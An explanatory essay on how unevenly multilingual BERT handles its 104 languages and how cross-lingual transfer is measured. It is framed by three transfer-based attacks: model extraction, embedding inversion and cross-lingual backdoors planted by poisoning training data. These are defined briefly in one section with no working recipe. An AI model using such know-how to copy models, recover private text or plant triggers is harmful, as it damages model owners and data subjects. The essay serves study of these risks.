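# Are all languages equal inside multilingual BERT? Differences in cross-lingual transfer and what they imply for transfer-based attacks

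## What is multilingual BERT, and what does it mean for a skill to cross languages?

Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, is a language model that Google released in November 2018. It is an encoder, which means it turns text into vectors (lists of numbers that other software can use to classify, tag or search the text) and does not generate text. Google trained it as one network with one vocabulary on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, from English and German to Yoruba and Volapük. Researchers soon found that if they taught mBERT a task with English examples, it could often do the task in other languages too. How well it does this varies a great deal between languages, and the reach of an attack that depends on the same ability may vary too.

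Suppose somebody trains a classifier on labelled English sentences and then runs it on Hindi sentences.

### Learning from raw text

The classifier starts with pre-training, in which the network learns from unlabelled text. The method is the one Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used for the original English model in *BERT*. A program picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage at random, and the network predicts each one from the words on both sides. The program replaces 80% of the picked pieces with a blank and 10% with a random piece, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't blank them all because the text the network processes after pre-training contains no blanks. The network is also given pairs of passages and predicts whether the second really followed the first, as it does in half the pairs. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the network's parameters. After training,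 the vector for a word depends on its surroundings, so "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan".

The pieces come from a fixed list called the subword vocabulary. Frequent words have their own entries, while rarer ones are split into fragments, so "untranslatable" might become "un", "translat" and "able". English BERT's list has 30,000 entries. mBERT has a single list for all its languages, which Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, put at 115,000 entries and *Rethinking embedding coupling in pretrained language models* (2021) puts at 120,000.

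That list accounts for nearly all of mBERT's extra size. The base version of English BERT has 110 million parameters, and mBERT, by the 2021 count, has 178 million. Each vocabulary entry has a vector of 768 numbers, so 90,000 more entries add about 69 million parameters, almost exactly the difference. The twelve layers that process the text are no larger than in the English model, and all 104 languages share them.

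### 104 Wikipedias of very unequal size

Google chose the languages with the largest Wikipedias and used the text as it stood. An earlier version from the same month covered 102 languages, without Thai and Mongolian. The training data contained no translations or dictionaries. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, point out that the model also has no marker for the language of its input and no mechanism to push a sentence and its translation towards similar vectors. Training therefore treated the English and Hindi articles on Delhi as two unrelated texts.

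The difficulty was proportion. Wu and Dredze compared the archive files of the different Wikipedias and found 15.5 GB for English, the largest, and 10 MB for Yoruba, the smallest, a ratio of about 1,550. If Google had sampled in proportion to size, the network would have practised on some 1,550 English passages for every Yoruba one. Equal sampling fails in the opposite way, since the same few Yoruba articles would come round so often that the network would start to memorise them. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, call the choice a zero-sum game and give the usual compromise as a formula:

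p(L) ∝ |L|^α

Here |L| is the amount of text in language L, and p(L) is the probability that the next training passage comes from that language. The languages keep their natural proportions when α is 1 and get equal shares when it is 0. Google set α to 0.7 for mBERT, a value that Xue and colleagues also report. Since 1,550 to the power 0.7 is about 170, English passages came up roughly 170 times as often as Yoruba ones instead of 1,550 times. Each Yoruba passage therefore appeared in training about nine times as often as each English one.

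Hindi falls between these extremes. Wu and Dredze put its Wikipedia at 88 to 177 MB, so the English one is about 90 to 175 times larger. Smoothing reduces that ratio to roughly 23 to 37. Wu and Dredze report these sizes as WikiSize, the base-2 logarithm of the archive's size in megabytes, so each additional point means a doubling in size. Rounded, English has a WikiSize of 14, Hindi 7 and Yoruba 3.

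All these ratios are rough, because the English archive is a compressed file and Wu and Dredze used the newest one available to them, not the text Google used in 2018. But their direction is not in doubt. Smoothing could only repeat the text a small Wikipedia already had, and mBERT does handle many of the smallest languages worse.

### Taught in English, tested in Hindi

Google did the pre-training, but anyone can do the next step, fine-tuning, in which the pre-trained network learns a particular task from labelled examples. One such task is natural language inference, where the model receives two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard multilingual test for this task, which covers 15 languages, including Hindi. In one of its English pairs, the first sentence is "You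 don't have to stay there", the second is "You can leave", and the label is entailment.

Both sentences go into mBERT as one sequence, with a special marker in front. The last layer produces a vector for every position. The classifier takes the marker's vector, which has 768 numbers, and multiplies it by a table of weights with one row for each of the three labels. These 2,304 weights are the only parameters that fine-tuning adds. Rescaling the product gives a probability for each label. When the right label gets a low probability, the training procedure adjusts both the new weights and all of mBERT's existing ones. The English training set has 392,702 pairs. Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pre-training. Devlin and colleagues say that one of Google's specialised processors can reproduce any result in their paper within an hour.

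Researchers then test the model on the Hindi pairs without further training. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. The model is trained on labelled examples in a source language, here English, and tested in a target language, here Hindi, for which it has had no labelled examples of the task. The "zero" refers only to labels, because mBERT's pre-training data included the whole Hindi Wikipedia. The test also involves no translation system. For comparison, researchers also translate the training set into Hindi, or translate each Hindi sentence into English before classifying it, but neither method tests whether the skill itself has crossed languages.

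The source language need not be English. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to label word classes in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, and it then labelled 91% of words correctly in Hindi, which uses Devanagari. English is the most common source because many tasks have training data only in English, as Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) explain in *XTREME*, a benchmark of nine tasks in 40 languages. They also note that English is not the best source for every target language.

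*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that mBERT, trained on inference in English, labels 82.1% of English pairs and 60.0% of Hindi pairs correctly. Guessing would get 33.3%, because the crowd workers who made the test paired each first sentence with one new sentence for each of the three labels. Accuracy in Hindi is well above guessing but well below accuracy in English, so the skill transferred only in part.

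Chance is a low bar for judging the 60.0%. The XNLI paper cites a system that saw only one sentence of each pair and still scored 53% on similar English data, helped by giveaway words such as "never" in contradictions. The result is also not strictly zero-shot, because the researchers used labelled pairs in each target language to choose which fine-tuned version of mBERT to keep, though not to train it. With another model of the period, choosing one version for all languages lowered the average by 0.6 points, so the effect is probably small. None of this explains why skills cross languages at all when the pre-training included no translations.

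### The other tasks

Inference is a task about whole sentences, but much of the evidence on mBERT comes from word-level tasks. For these, the added layer uses the vector of each word (or of its first piece) instead of the vector at the marker.

- Named entity recognition marks the names in a text and sorts them into types such as person, place and organisation.
- Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word its grammatical class, such as noun or verb, from a common set of 17.
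- Dependency parsing finds, for each word, the word on which it depends grammatically, and names the relation, for instance subject or object.
- Question answering, in the form that these benchmarks use, means marking the stretch of a given paragraph that answers a question.

Inference scores are plain accuracy. For named entities and question answering, researchers mostly report F1, the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of the share of the model's answers that are correct and the share of the correct answers that it finds. Parsing scores measure the share of words that the parser attaches to the correct word, and some versions also require the correct relation. A score of 70 in one task is therefore not directly comparable to a score of 70 in another.

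### XLM-R, and who still uses mBERT

Facebook's XLM-R, introduced by Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues in 2019, is the encoder most often studied alongside mBERT. It also learns by filling gaps in text, but it was trained on more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages and has a vocabulary of 250,000 pieces. Its sampling exponent of 0.3 favours small languages more strongly than mBERT's does. With that exponent, a ratio of 1,550 between the amounts of text in two languages would shrink to about 9.

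After training on inference in English, the larger version of XLM-R scores 89.1% in English and 76.9% in Hindi, which is 7 points better than mBERT in English and almost 17 better in Hindi. The comparison is not quite fair, because this version has twice as many layers as mBERT. But the smaller version has twelve layers, like mBERT, and still reaches 72.4% in Hindi, so most of the Hindi gain did not need a deeper network. More text, longer training and a bigger vocabulary are more likely causes, but these two scores don't show how much each contributed.

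XLM-R has largely replaced mBERT. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *MMBERT*, write that mBERT is "generally not used" because XLM-R is better, and they describe XLM-R as still ubiquitous. Their own encoder covers more than 1,800 languages and beats the smaller XLM-R on inference and question answering, though not on named entities or tagging. "Generally not used" may be a little strong, because the mBERT entry in ali-vakil's *reference models*, a user's collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows a count of 3.39 million, most likely monthly downloads. Findings about mBERT describe a model from 2018, and whether they hold for its successors has to be checked case by case.

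### Two meanings of "transfer-based attack"

In most writing on machine learning security, an attack transfers when it is made on one model and also works on another. The typical case is an adversarial input, a text or picture with small deliberate changes that cause a model to err. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim model (the one under attack) makes the input on a different model and relies on both to make the same mistake. A draft taxonomy by NIST (2023), the US government's standards institute, reflects this usage. It lists "Transferability of Attacks" next to the sections on evasion, the family that includes adversarial inputs, and puts backdoors and privacy attacks under other headings.

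Here, "transfer-based attack" instead means an attack that someone prepares in one language to have an effect in another, whether it involves one model or several. The Hindi classifier shows why differences between languages could matter. If a harmless skill loses 22 points between English and Hindi, an attack that relies on the same transfer might also be weaker in Hindi. It might not, since an attack can succeed with much weaker transfer than a classifier needs, so each kind of attack needs its own evidence. Three kinds have enough research to examine: model extraction, embedding inversion and backdoors.

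In model extraction, someone copies a model by sending it queries and training their own model on the answers. Suppose a company sells access to an English-only classifier. If someone builds a copy of it on mBERT, the copy may also work in Hindi.

In embedding inversion, an attacker trains a second model to reconstruct a text from its vector. This could expose the documents of a search service that stores their vectors and treats them as unreadable. The cross-lingual question is whether a reconstruction model trained only on English can recover text in other languages.

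A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. The model works normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. In the cross-lingual version, the poisoned examples are all in one language, and the attacker hopes the trigger will also work on inputs in another.

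## Does multilingual BERT represent all of its languages equally well?

mBERT's scores differ between languages. After fine-tuning on labelled sentences in the language being tested, it gets an F1 of 96.6 for recognising names in Malagasy and 53.5 in Kannada. The Malagasy Wikipedia is smaller than the Kannada one, so the amount of pre-training text cannot fully explain the difference.

Both scores come from Wu and Dredze, who set out to test mBERT in nearly all of its languages after their earlier evaluation had covered 39, mostly ones with large Wikipedias. They measured within-language performance by training and testing mBERT on each task in the same language, so the scores don't include any loss from transfer between languages. If mBERT does badly in Yoruba after training on labeled Yoruba data, a mismatch between Yoruba and English can't be the cause.

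They tested entity recognition in 99 languages, and part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing in 54. For each language they fine-tuned a separate copy of mBERT for 10,000 steps, tried six combinations of learning rate and batch size, and kept the version that did best on a development set.

Raw scores are hard to compare across languages because each language has its own test sentences, and some sets are much easier than others. Wu and Dredze therefore compared mBERT with earlier published systems. For names, the baseline is a smaller network that Pan, Zhang and colleagues trained separately for each language, without BERT, in *Cross-lingual Name Tagging and Linking for 282 Languages* (2017). For tagging and parsing, it is the top-ranked system of a 2018 parsing competition, which builds on ELMo, an older pre-trained language model.

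### Names in 99 languages

Wu and Dredze grouped the languages by WikiSize, where each extra point means a Wikipedia about twice as large. The table gives each group's average F1. The averages for WikiSize 7, and the baseline average for 12, are calculated from the scores of individual languages.

| WikiSize | Languages | Baseline | mBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 93.1 | 82.2 | −10.9 |
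| 4 | 6 | 91.6 | 81.3 | −10.3 |
| 5 | 19 | 83.2 | 77.4 | −5.8 |
| 6 | 12 | 88.0 | 85.8 | −2.2 |
| 7 | 15 | 86.6 | 91.0 | +4.4 |
| 8 | 15 | 84.7 | 91.3 | +6.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 91.4 | 92.3 | +0.9 |
| 10 | 7 | 92.5 | 92.8 | +0.3 |
| 11 | 6 | 89.1 | 84.3 | −4.8 |
| 12 | 4 | 91.6 | 90.8 | −0.8 |
| 14 (English) | 1 | 91.8 | 84.6 | −7.2 |

mBERT does best against the baseline in the middle of the range. Below WikiSize 6 it wins in only seven of 29 languages. From this Wu and Dredze concluded that, for the 30% of languages with the least text, mBERT is worse than using no pre-trained language model at all. They also concluded that joint training hurts the top 10%.

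The claim about the languages with the largest Wikipedias is the weaker of the two. Cebuano accounts for most of the deficit at WikiSize 11, which shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.1 without it. At WikiSize 12 the difference is under a point. That leaves English, which shows no such deficit in the other tasks. On one English collection, mBERT tags 96.7% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for the baseline, and attaches 92.0% of words to the right word, compared with 87.6%. The name tagger is not a monolingual BERT, so mBERT's loss to it doesn't show that a monolingual BERT would do better. For that point, Wu and Dredze cite Google's statement that mBERT does worse in English than an English-only model of the same capacity.

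### Tagging and parsing

The groups differ less on the other two tasks. In tagging, mBERT's group averages range from 92.4% to 97.9% and are within about a point of the baseline in most groups. Some of the largest gains are in languages where the baseline was very weak. In Kazakh, mBERT tags 76.4% of words correctly, compared with 60.0% for the baseline, and in Armenian 94.6%, compared with 71.9%. The Armenian gain may partly reflect a change in the data, since the baseline's scores come from version 2.2 of the annotated collections and mBERT's from version 2.3, though Wu and Dredze call the changes between versions minor.

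In parsing, mBERT is usually better than the baseline competition system at identifying which word another word depends on, but usually worse when it must also name the relation correctly. On one of two Finnish collections, it matches the baseline on the first measure (91.3% against 91.2%) but trails on the second (81.6% against 88.9%). Wu and Dredze attribute this to training, since the baseline learned tagging and parsing together, while their mBERT parser had no information about parts of speech.

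The finding about the bottom 30% rests on named entity recognition alone, because these other tasks include almost no languages with the smallest Wikipedias. Their detailed scores cover 45 languages, counting the two written forms of Norwegian separately, and only Irish is below WikiSize 6. mBERT does reasonably well on Irish. It beats the baseline in tagging and in identifying which words attach to which, but loses by 1.3 points when the type of relation must also be correct.

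### The exceptions

Several languages with little text gain from mBERT. It scores 70.2 in Burmese, against 51.5 for the baseline, and 90.8 in Luxembourgish, against 81.5, though both languages have a WikiSize of only 5. The Burmese gain owes much to a poor baseline. Pan and colleagues found that their tagger did badly in Chinese, Thai and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. Burmese doesn't regularly use them either. Thai shows a similar gain, from 56.2 for the baseline to 74.0 for mBERT. Luxembourgish is closely related to German, and mBERT had plenty of German text to learn from. But mBERT trails the baseline by 12 points in Bavarian, which is also close to German.

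Cebuano and Waray, two languages of the Philippines, are exceptions of the opposite kind. The Cebuano Wikipedia is in the same size group as the Italian one, yet mBERT scores 72.4 against the baseline's 96.3. In Waray, with a WikiSize of 8, it scores 78.0 against 94.9. One likely reason is that both Wikipedias contain little varied language for their size. Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, wrote most of their articles, largely short entries on species and places that follow a template. Wu and Dredze did not test this explanation.

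The other reason is the labelled data, which affects far more than these two languages. The public copy of the dataset, Hugging Face's *wikiann*, has 300 labelled Cebuano sentences in total, while Pan and colleagues had 68,000 labelled Cebuano names.

### Did both systems learn from the same sentences?

The dataset exists in two versions. Pan and colleagues used 70% of their selected sentences for training and 30% for testing. Rahimi, Li and Cohn (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Transfer for NER*, divided the data again to balance the types of name, some of which were far more common than others. In Pan and colleagues' Latin data, for example, 84% of the names are places. The public copies use Rahimi, Li and Cohn's division. TensorFlow's copy lists 176 languages and, for a language such as Acehnese, 100 sentences each for training, development and testing. Balancing might explain why the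 Cebuano data shrank so much, if nearly all of its names are places, but this is a guess.

Wu and Dredze credit the data to Pan and colleagues without naming a version, but they discuss languages "with only 100 labeled sentences", which fits the later division. In the public copy, Cebuano, Bashkir, Bavarian, Chechen and Chuvash each have 300 sentences in total. mBERT trails the baseline by 12 to 24 points in these five languages.

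If Wu and Dredze did use the later version, the baseline could have learned from tens of thousands of Cebuano names, while mBERT had 100 sentences. They write that their comparison controls for the amount of labelled data, but in that case it would not for the languages where this matters most.

Rahimi and colleagues also trained taggers on their own division of the data, using the same general kind of network as Pan and colleagues, and the two sets of results can differ widely. In Bulgarian, mBERT scores 93.5, compared with 65.8 for Pan and colleagues' tagger and 90 for Rahimi and colleagues', so most of mBERT's apparent gain disappears against the newer baseline. In Turkish, mBERT's 93.3 is below the older baseline of 96.9 but above the newer one of 90. Across the 41 languages in the newer experiment, the tagger without BERT averages 89.2 and mBERT averages 92.5.

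All 41 have a WikiSize of 6 or more, so they provide no direct evidence about the smallest Wikipedias. When Rahimi and colleagues gave their tagger only 100 training sentences per language, its average fell to 62.1. mBERT scored between 72 and 85 in the five languages just listed, and 80.5 in Yoruba, which also has 100 training sentences according to *MasakhaNER* (2021), which built a human-labelled dataset for African languages. The two sets of scores aren't properly comparable because the languages and test sentences differ, but they cast doubt on the idea that a model without pre-training would have done better with the same 100 sentences. Training Pan and colleagues' tagger on exactly those sentences would settle the question.

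### What happens when labelled data enters the calculation

Four related languages of southern India show how much the labels matter. *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?* (2025) lists how many training sentences the public dataset has for each. mBERT's scores from 2020 are next to these counts.

| Language | WikiSize | Training sentences | mBERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
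| Kannada | 6 | 100 | 53.5 |
| Telugu | 7 | 1,000 | 80.0 |
| Malayalam | 7 | 10,000 | 86.0 |
| Tamil | 7 | 15,000 | 87.8 |

The Wikipedias differ little in size, and the scores rise with the number of labelled sentences.

Wu and Dredze found the same tendency across all their languages when they used linear regression to predict F1 from a language's WikiSize, its number of labelled sentences, or both, with each measured in doublings. When each is used alone, a doubling of the Wikipedia goes with a gain of 1.5 points, and a doubling of the labelled data with a gain of 3.5. When both are in the model, a doubling of the labelled data still goes with a gain of 2.9 points, but a doubling of the Wikipedia goes with a loss of 1.4. The 95% interval for that loss is 0.6 to 2.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

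The sign changes because the labelled sentences come from Wikipedia, so languages with larger Wikipedias usually have more of them. The simple regression therefore attributes the labels' effect to WikiSize. Once the model accounts for labels, a larger Wikipedia goes with a lower score among languages that have equally many labelled sentences.

The rise in mBERT's scores from small to large Wikipedias could therefore come entirely from the labelled data, and doesn't show that more text makes a better model. It would also be wrong to conclude that more text does harm. Larger Wikipedias probably mention a wider range of people and organisations, which makes their test sentences harder, and a language like Cebuano, with a huge Wikipedia but only 100 training sentences, pulls the regression line down. Wu and Dredze say that the regression can't show why mBERT does poorly in some languages.

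The published coefficients also probably contain an error. In ordinary least-squares regression on one set of languages, the gain from labelled data alone must equal its gain in the joint model plus an indirect part, which is the WikiSize coefficient multiplied by the slope of WikiSize on labelled data. Wu and Dredze put that slope at over 0.5, and the WikiSize coefficient is negative, so the indirect part lowers the gain by at least 0.7 points. The gain from labelled data alone should therefore be at most 2.9 minus 0.7, or 2.2 points, but they report 3.5. Swapping the two figures for labelled data gives 3.5 minus 0.7, or 2.8, which is close to 2.9. The WikiSize coefficient would still be negative after the swap.

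### Labels that a program made

Pan and colleagues labelled the names in these sentences automatically. They first trained a classifier to sort English Wikipedia pages into people, organisations and places, using facts from a database (a page with a birth date is probably about a person). They then followed the links from each English page to its counterparts in other languages. Wherever an article linked to one of those pages, they labelled the linked words as a name of the same type. Because Wikipedia's editors usually link only the first mention of a name, the researchers trained a tagger on these labels to mark further mentions.

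A high score on such data means that a system reproduces the program's labels, which can be easy when the sentences are formulaic. Pan and colleagues warn that their results are not comparable with those on human-labelled text. They also tested their taggers on news and forum posts in nine languages, where people had marked the names. F1 fell from 94.0 on Wikipedia to 37.6 on this text in Yoruba, and from 98.3 to 44.2 in Uzbek. Taggers trained on human labels instead scored 55.1 and 56.0. The baseline's average of 93.1 for the smallest Wikipedias is therefore not evidence that good name recognisers existed for those languages in 2017.

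Later researchers have found similar problems. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) describes the dataset as very different from typical human-labelled news data, though probably better than nothing where no other labels exist. *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?* compares models trained on the Wikipedia labels with models trained on Universal NER, a higher-quality dataset. In Danish, 20,000 Wikipedia sentences gave scores of 0.71 and 0.72 under two training methods, while 4,383 Universal NER sentences gave 0.83 and 0.85. In Swedish, the Wikipedia labels gave 0.29 and 0.36, compared with 0.58 and 0.89 for Universal NER. These problems don't change what Wu and Dredze measured, but they limit how far the scores apply outside Wikipedia. mBERT also had an advantage on this test because it had been trained on Wikipedia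 text.

### Would a language do better with its own model?

mBERT's weakness in small languages could be a matter of crowding. If a hundred larger languages take up most of the model, Mongolian might do better alone. Wu and Dredze tested this by pre-training monolingual BERTs for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba, whose Wikipedias gave them between 0.9 million tokens (Yoruba) and 28.8 million (Afrikaans).

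They tried four designs for each language. The first copied English BERT, with twelve layers and a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces. Each of the others made one change to it, either reducing the layers to six, reducing the vocabulary to 10,000, or shortening the passages so that more could be processed at once. Shorter passages worked best overall. The table shows the F1 for names, with the best of the four monolingual models in each language.

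| Language | WikiSize | Baseline | mBERT | Best monolingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 7 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| Afrikaans | 6 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 91.8 |
| Mongolian | 5 | 76.4 | 64.7 | 58.9 |
| Yoruba | 3 | 94.0 | 80.5 | 80.2 |

The Afrikaans baseline here is corrected to 85.7. Wu and Dredze print 94.0 in their table for this experiment but 85.7 in their full list of languages. Pan and colleagues' original results confirm 85.7 for Afrikaans and list 94.0 for Yoruba, so somebody probably copied the Yoruba figure into the wrong column. With the correction, mBERT scores almost eight points above the Afrikaans baseline instead of narrowly below it, and even the monolingual BERT scores six points above it.

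mBERT beat every monolingual model in all the tasks except Latvian tagging, where one of them was ahead by less than 0.1 points. The smallest differences mean nothing, though. Yoruba has 100 test sentences, and if each contains one or two names, a single name moves the score by roughly half a point to a point. The monolingual scores were also unstable. In Mongolian, the smaller vocabulary lowered the F1 from 56.2 to 41.7, while in Yoruba it raised the F1 from 72.6 to 80.2.

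Wu and Dredze then trained two bilingual models, one on Latvian and Lithuanian and the other on Afrikaans and Dutch. Lithuanian is related to Latvian and has a Wikipedia of similar size, while the Dutch Wikipedia is more than ten times as large as the Afrikaans one. Compared with monolingual models of the same design, the Latvian-Lithuanian model scored only 0.2 F1 points higher at recognizing names in Latvian, and the Afrikaans-Dutch model scored about 1.0 point higher in Afrikaans. Parsing scores that included relations rose by 1.7 points for Afrikaans and 0.2 for Latvian. Both bilingual models still trailed mBERT in most comparisons, although the Latvian-Lithuanian model was slightly better at tagging.

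These experiments count against the idea that a small language would do better with its own BERT. Latvian, Afrikaans and Mongolian all seem to gain something from the other languages in mBERT, and the evidence for Yoruba doesn't contradict this. The experiments don't rule out crowding, because a language can gain from sharing a model and still lose something to a shared vocabulary or limited capacity. Wu and Dredze also trained each model for only about 20 hours on one graphics processor. The Latvian and Afrikaans models were still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have closed their gaps with mBERT. It would have helped the Mongolian and Yoruba models less, because they had already begun to memorise their training text.

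The results for these pairs also can't separate the benefit of a related language from the benefit of more text. Dutch is closely related to Afrikaans and has much more text, and Wu and Dredze did not train Afrikaans with an unrelated language that has as much text as Dutch.

Their explanation is that BERT's way of learning needs more text than these Wikipedias contain. They suggested either collecting more text or finding a method that learns more from the existing text. Mongolian, for example, has about 6 million tokens on Wikipedia and 248 million in the web text used to train XLM-R, enough to raise its WikiSize from 5 to about 10. Wu (2022) reprints the study in his doctoral thesis, *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?*, with the wrong Afrikaans figure uncorrected. He reports that researchers had by then tried both approaches. More text led to XLM-R, and a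 more efficient method led to an encoder called XLM-E, which performs better.

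## How is transfer from English to another language measured?

Researchers use a separate test to measure how well an English-trained classifier works in Hindi, because Wu and Dredze's within-language scores don't show this. The procedure is simple, but small choices in it can change a score by several points.

### The protocol

1. Researchers fine-tune the encoder on labelled English examples and save copies of it, called checkpoints, at intervals.
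2. They score each checkpoint on a development set, a batch of labelled English examples outside both the training and the test data, and keep the best one. They choose settings such as the learning rate in the same way.
3. They run that checkpoint on test examples in the target language and count the correct answers.

Researchers use labels in the target language only to score the model's answers. Hu and colleagues followed these rules in XTREME and encouraged others to tune on English data too.

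Studies differ most at the second step. In *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021) skipped it for mBERT and always trained for five passes through the data. Marone and colleagues tried seven learning rates and several lengths of training, then reported each model's best result on each task, chosen "in an oracle fashion". That phrase usually means choosing by target-language scores, which someone with only English labels doesn't have.

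### Putting a number on the loss

Let E(en) be a model's score in English, E(T) its score in a target language T, and c the score expected from guessing. Three measures of transfer follow.

gap = E(en) − E(T)

ratio = E(T) / E(en)

chance-corrected ratio = (E(T) − c) / (E(en) − c)

Marone and colleagues report XNLI scores for two sizes of their encoder, mmBERT, and for EuroBERT. Both encoders date from 2025, and EuroBERT covers 15 languages, including Hindi. Chance accuracy (c) on XNLI is 33.3%.

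| Model | English | Hindi | Gap | Ratio | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mmBERT base | 85.9 | 71.1 | 14.8 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| mmBERT small | 85.8 | 67.9 | 17.9 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| EuroBERT | 84.7 | 60.6 | 24.1 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

mmBERT base and EuroBERT are 1.2 points apart in English and 10.5 apart in Hindi, so the English score is a poor guide to the Hindi one. EuroBERT's gap is even a little larger than the 22.1 points of mBERT, which is seven years older.

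Correcting for chance matters because guessing alone would give EuroBERT 33.3 of its 60.6 points in Hindi. EuroBERT keeps only about half of its above-chance English accuracy in Hindi. Without the correction, a model that guessed in both languages would have a gap of zero and a ratio of 1, which would look like perfect transfer.

Hu and colleagues report the gap as the English score minus the average score across all the other languages. By this measure, mmBERT base has a gap of 9.1 points across the nine other languages in the comparison with EuroBERT, well below its gap for Hindi alone.

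For one model on one task, the three measures always rank languages in the same order, because E(en) and c are constants and only E(T) varies. Across tasks, the rankings can differ. On PAWS-X, where a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, mmBERT base scores 95.8% in English and 81.8% in Japanese. The gap of 14.0 points and the ratio of 0.85 are both slightly better than those for Hindi inference. But random guessing scores 50% on PAWS-X, and the chance-corrected ratio is 0.69, slightly worse than the 0.72 for Hindi.

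Turc and colleagues use a different denominator, which can change the order of languages within a single task:

Z(S→T) = E(M^S, T) / E(M^T, T)

Here M^S is the model fine-tuned in source language S, and M^T is the same model fine-tuned in the target language. Z is the share of the within-language score that training in another language recovers. For mBERT on XNLI, with English as the source, Z is 92.2% for German and 94.7% for Urdu. Plain accuracy gives the opposite order, with 70.0% for German and 57.2% for Urdu in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

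Both results can be right. mBERT may do nearly as well in Urdu after English training as it would after Urdu training, but still not do well after either. A rough calculation from the two papers' figures suggests that mBERT would reach about 76% in German after training in German, and 60% in Urdu after training in Urdu. The Urdu ratio may also be too high, because Turc and colleagues used machine-translated training data for every language except English, and a bad translation lowers the score after Urdu training, which is the ratio's denominator.

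They object to the gap because it ignores how hard the task is in the target language. This is a good reason to prefer their ratio when looking for the source of the loss. Someone who wants to know whether a copied classifier is useful in Urdu still needs the plain Urdu score.

### Within-language performance, transfer and alignment

Cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which a sentence and its translation get similar vectors. It is separate from within-language performance and zero-shot transfer. Researchers usually measure it by retrieving translations, which requires no task labels. The Tatoeba test in XTREME has up to 1,000 sentences per language, each with an English translation. The encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and a program finds each sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. The score is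 the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour is the right translation.

mBERT gets 38.7% on average. In a similar test called BUCC, which involves picking out translation pairs from larger collections in English and four other languages, its F1 is 56.7. The choice of vector affects the result. On BUCC, Hu and colleagues got better results by averaging the word vectors from mBERT's middle layers than from its first or last ones. The vector at the opening marker, which classifiers use, did relatively badly.

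A language can do well on one of the three quantities and badly on another. The next table compares mBERT's average F1 after training on English labels, on 1,000 examples in the target language, and on all available target-language data. The question answering test is TyDiQA-GoldP.

| Task | English labels | 1,000 target-language examples | All target-language data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 71.5 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
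| Named entity recognition | 62.2 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| Question answering | 59.7 | 58.7 | 74.5 |

A low zero-shot tagging score therefore doesn't mean that mBERT represents a language badly. A thousand labelled sentences recover most of the loss, so the vectors already held much of the necessary information, but English training didn't teach the model to use it. In question answering, training on 3,696 English examples works slightly better than training on 1,000 in the target language. In Urdu inference, unlike in tagging, transfer from English scores almost as well as training in Urdu, but both scores are low.

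One model can also transfer better than another but align languages less well. XLM, an earlier encoder that also learned from Wikipedia text, beats mBERT at inference (69.1% against 65.4%) but finds fewer translations on Tatoeba (32.6% against 38.7%). Marone and colleagues report a similar split between XLM-R and mGTE, a 2024 encoder. mGTE is slightly better on their XTREME average (71.1 against 70.4) but worse at finding translations (52.6 against 56.6). The second comparison is less direct because they first fine-tuned both models on English search data.

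One reason is probably that the tests depend on different properties of a vector. Retrieval fails if any wrong sentence is closer than the right one, whereas a classifier works as long as the vector falls on the correct side of a boundary. But retrieval can also be the easier test, because a few topic words may be enough to match a sentence to its translation, while an inference label can depend on a single "not". This difference may also matter for attacks. A stolen classifier has to transfer, while embedding inversion works directly on the vectors, so a good score on one test doesn't show whether the other kind of attack would work.

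### What XNLI and XTREME cover

*Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) notes that there was no commonly accepted standard for evaluating multilingual sentence vectors and calls XNLI the most notable effort towards one. XNLI's test set consists of 5,010 English pairs and their professional translations into 14 other languages. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, mBERT scores 80.8% in English, 73.5% in Spanish and 49.7% in Swahili, the lowest score among the 15 languages.

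Swahili is also the only one of the 14 with a WikiSize below 6, which puts it among the 30% of languages where Wu and Dredze found mBERT weakest. An XNLI average therefore mostly measures transfer to languages with fairly large Wikipedias.

Because every language has the same pairs, researchers can also check whether a model labels the same ones correctly in each language. Of the XNLI development pairs that mBERT labels correctly in English, it also labels an average of 71.8% correctly in another language. On pairs it gets wrong in English, it does no better than guessing in other languages. These figures roughly account for its average score of about 64% outside English, which is close to the sum of 72% of the 81% it labels correctly in English and a third of the other 19%.

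XTREME is broader, with nine tasks and 40 languages. Its successor, *XTREME-R* (2021), sorts those tasks into classification, structured prediction (tagging and named entity recognition), question answering and retrieval. Thirty-eight of the languages come from 12 families, and the other two, Basque and Korean, have no known relatives. Only named entity recognition covers all 40 languages. Tagging and Tatoeba cover 33 each, and the other tasks cover between five and 15.

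Only four of the 40 languages in XTREME have a WikiSize below 6, namely Burmese, Javanese, Swahili and Yoruba. By Hu and colleagues' count, all of these except Swahili appear in just one dataset, which must be the one for names, whose labels were generated by a program. So even XTREME provides little evidence about mBERT's weakest languages.

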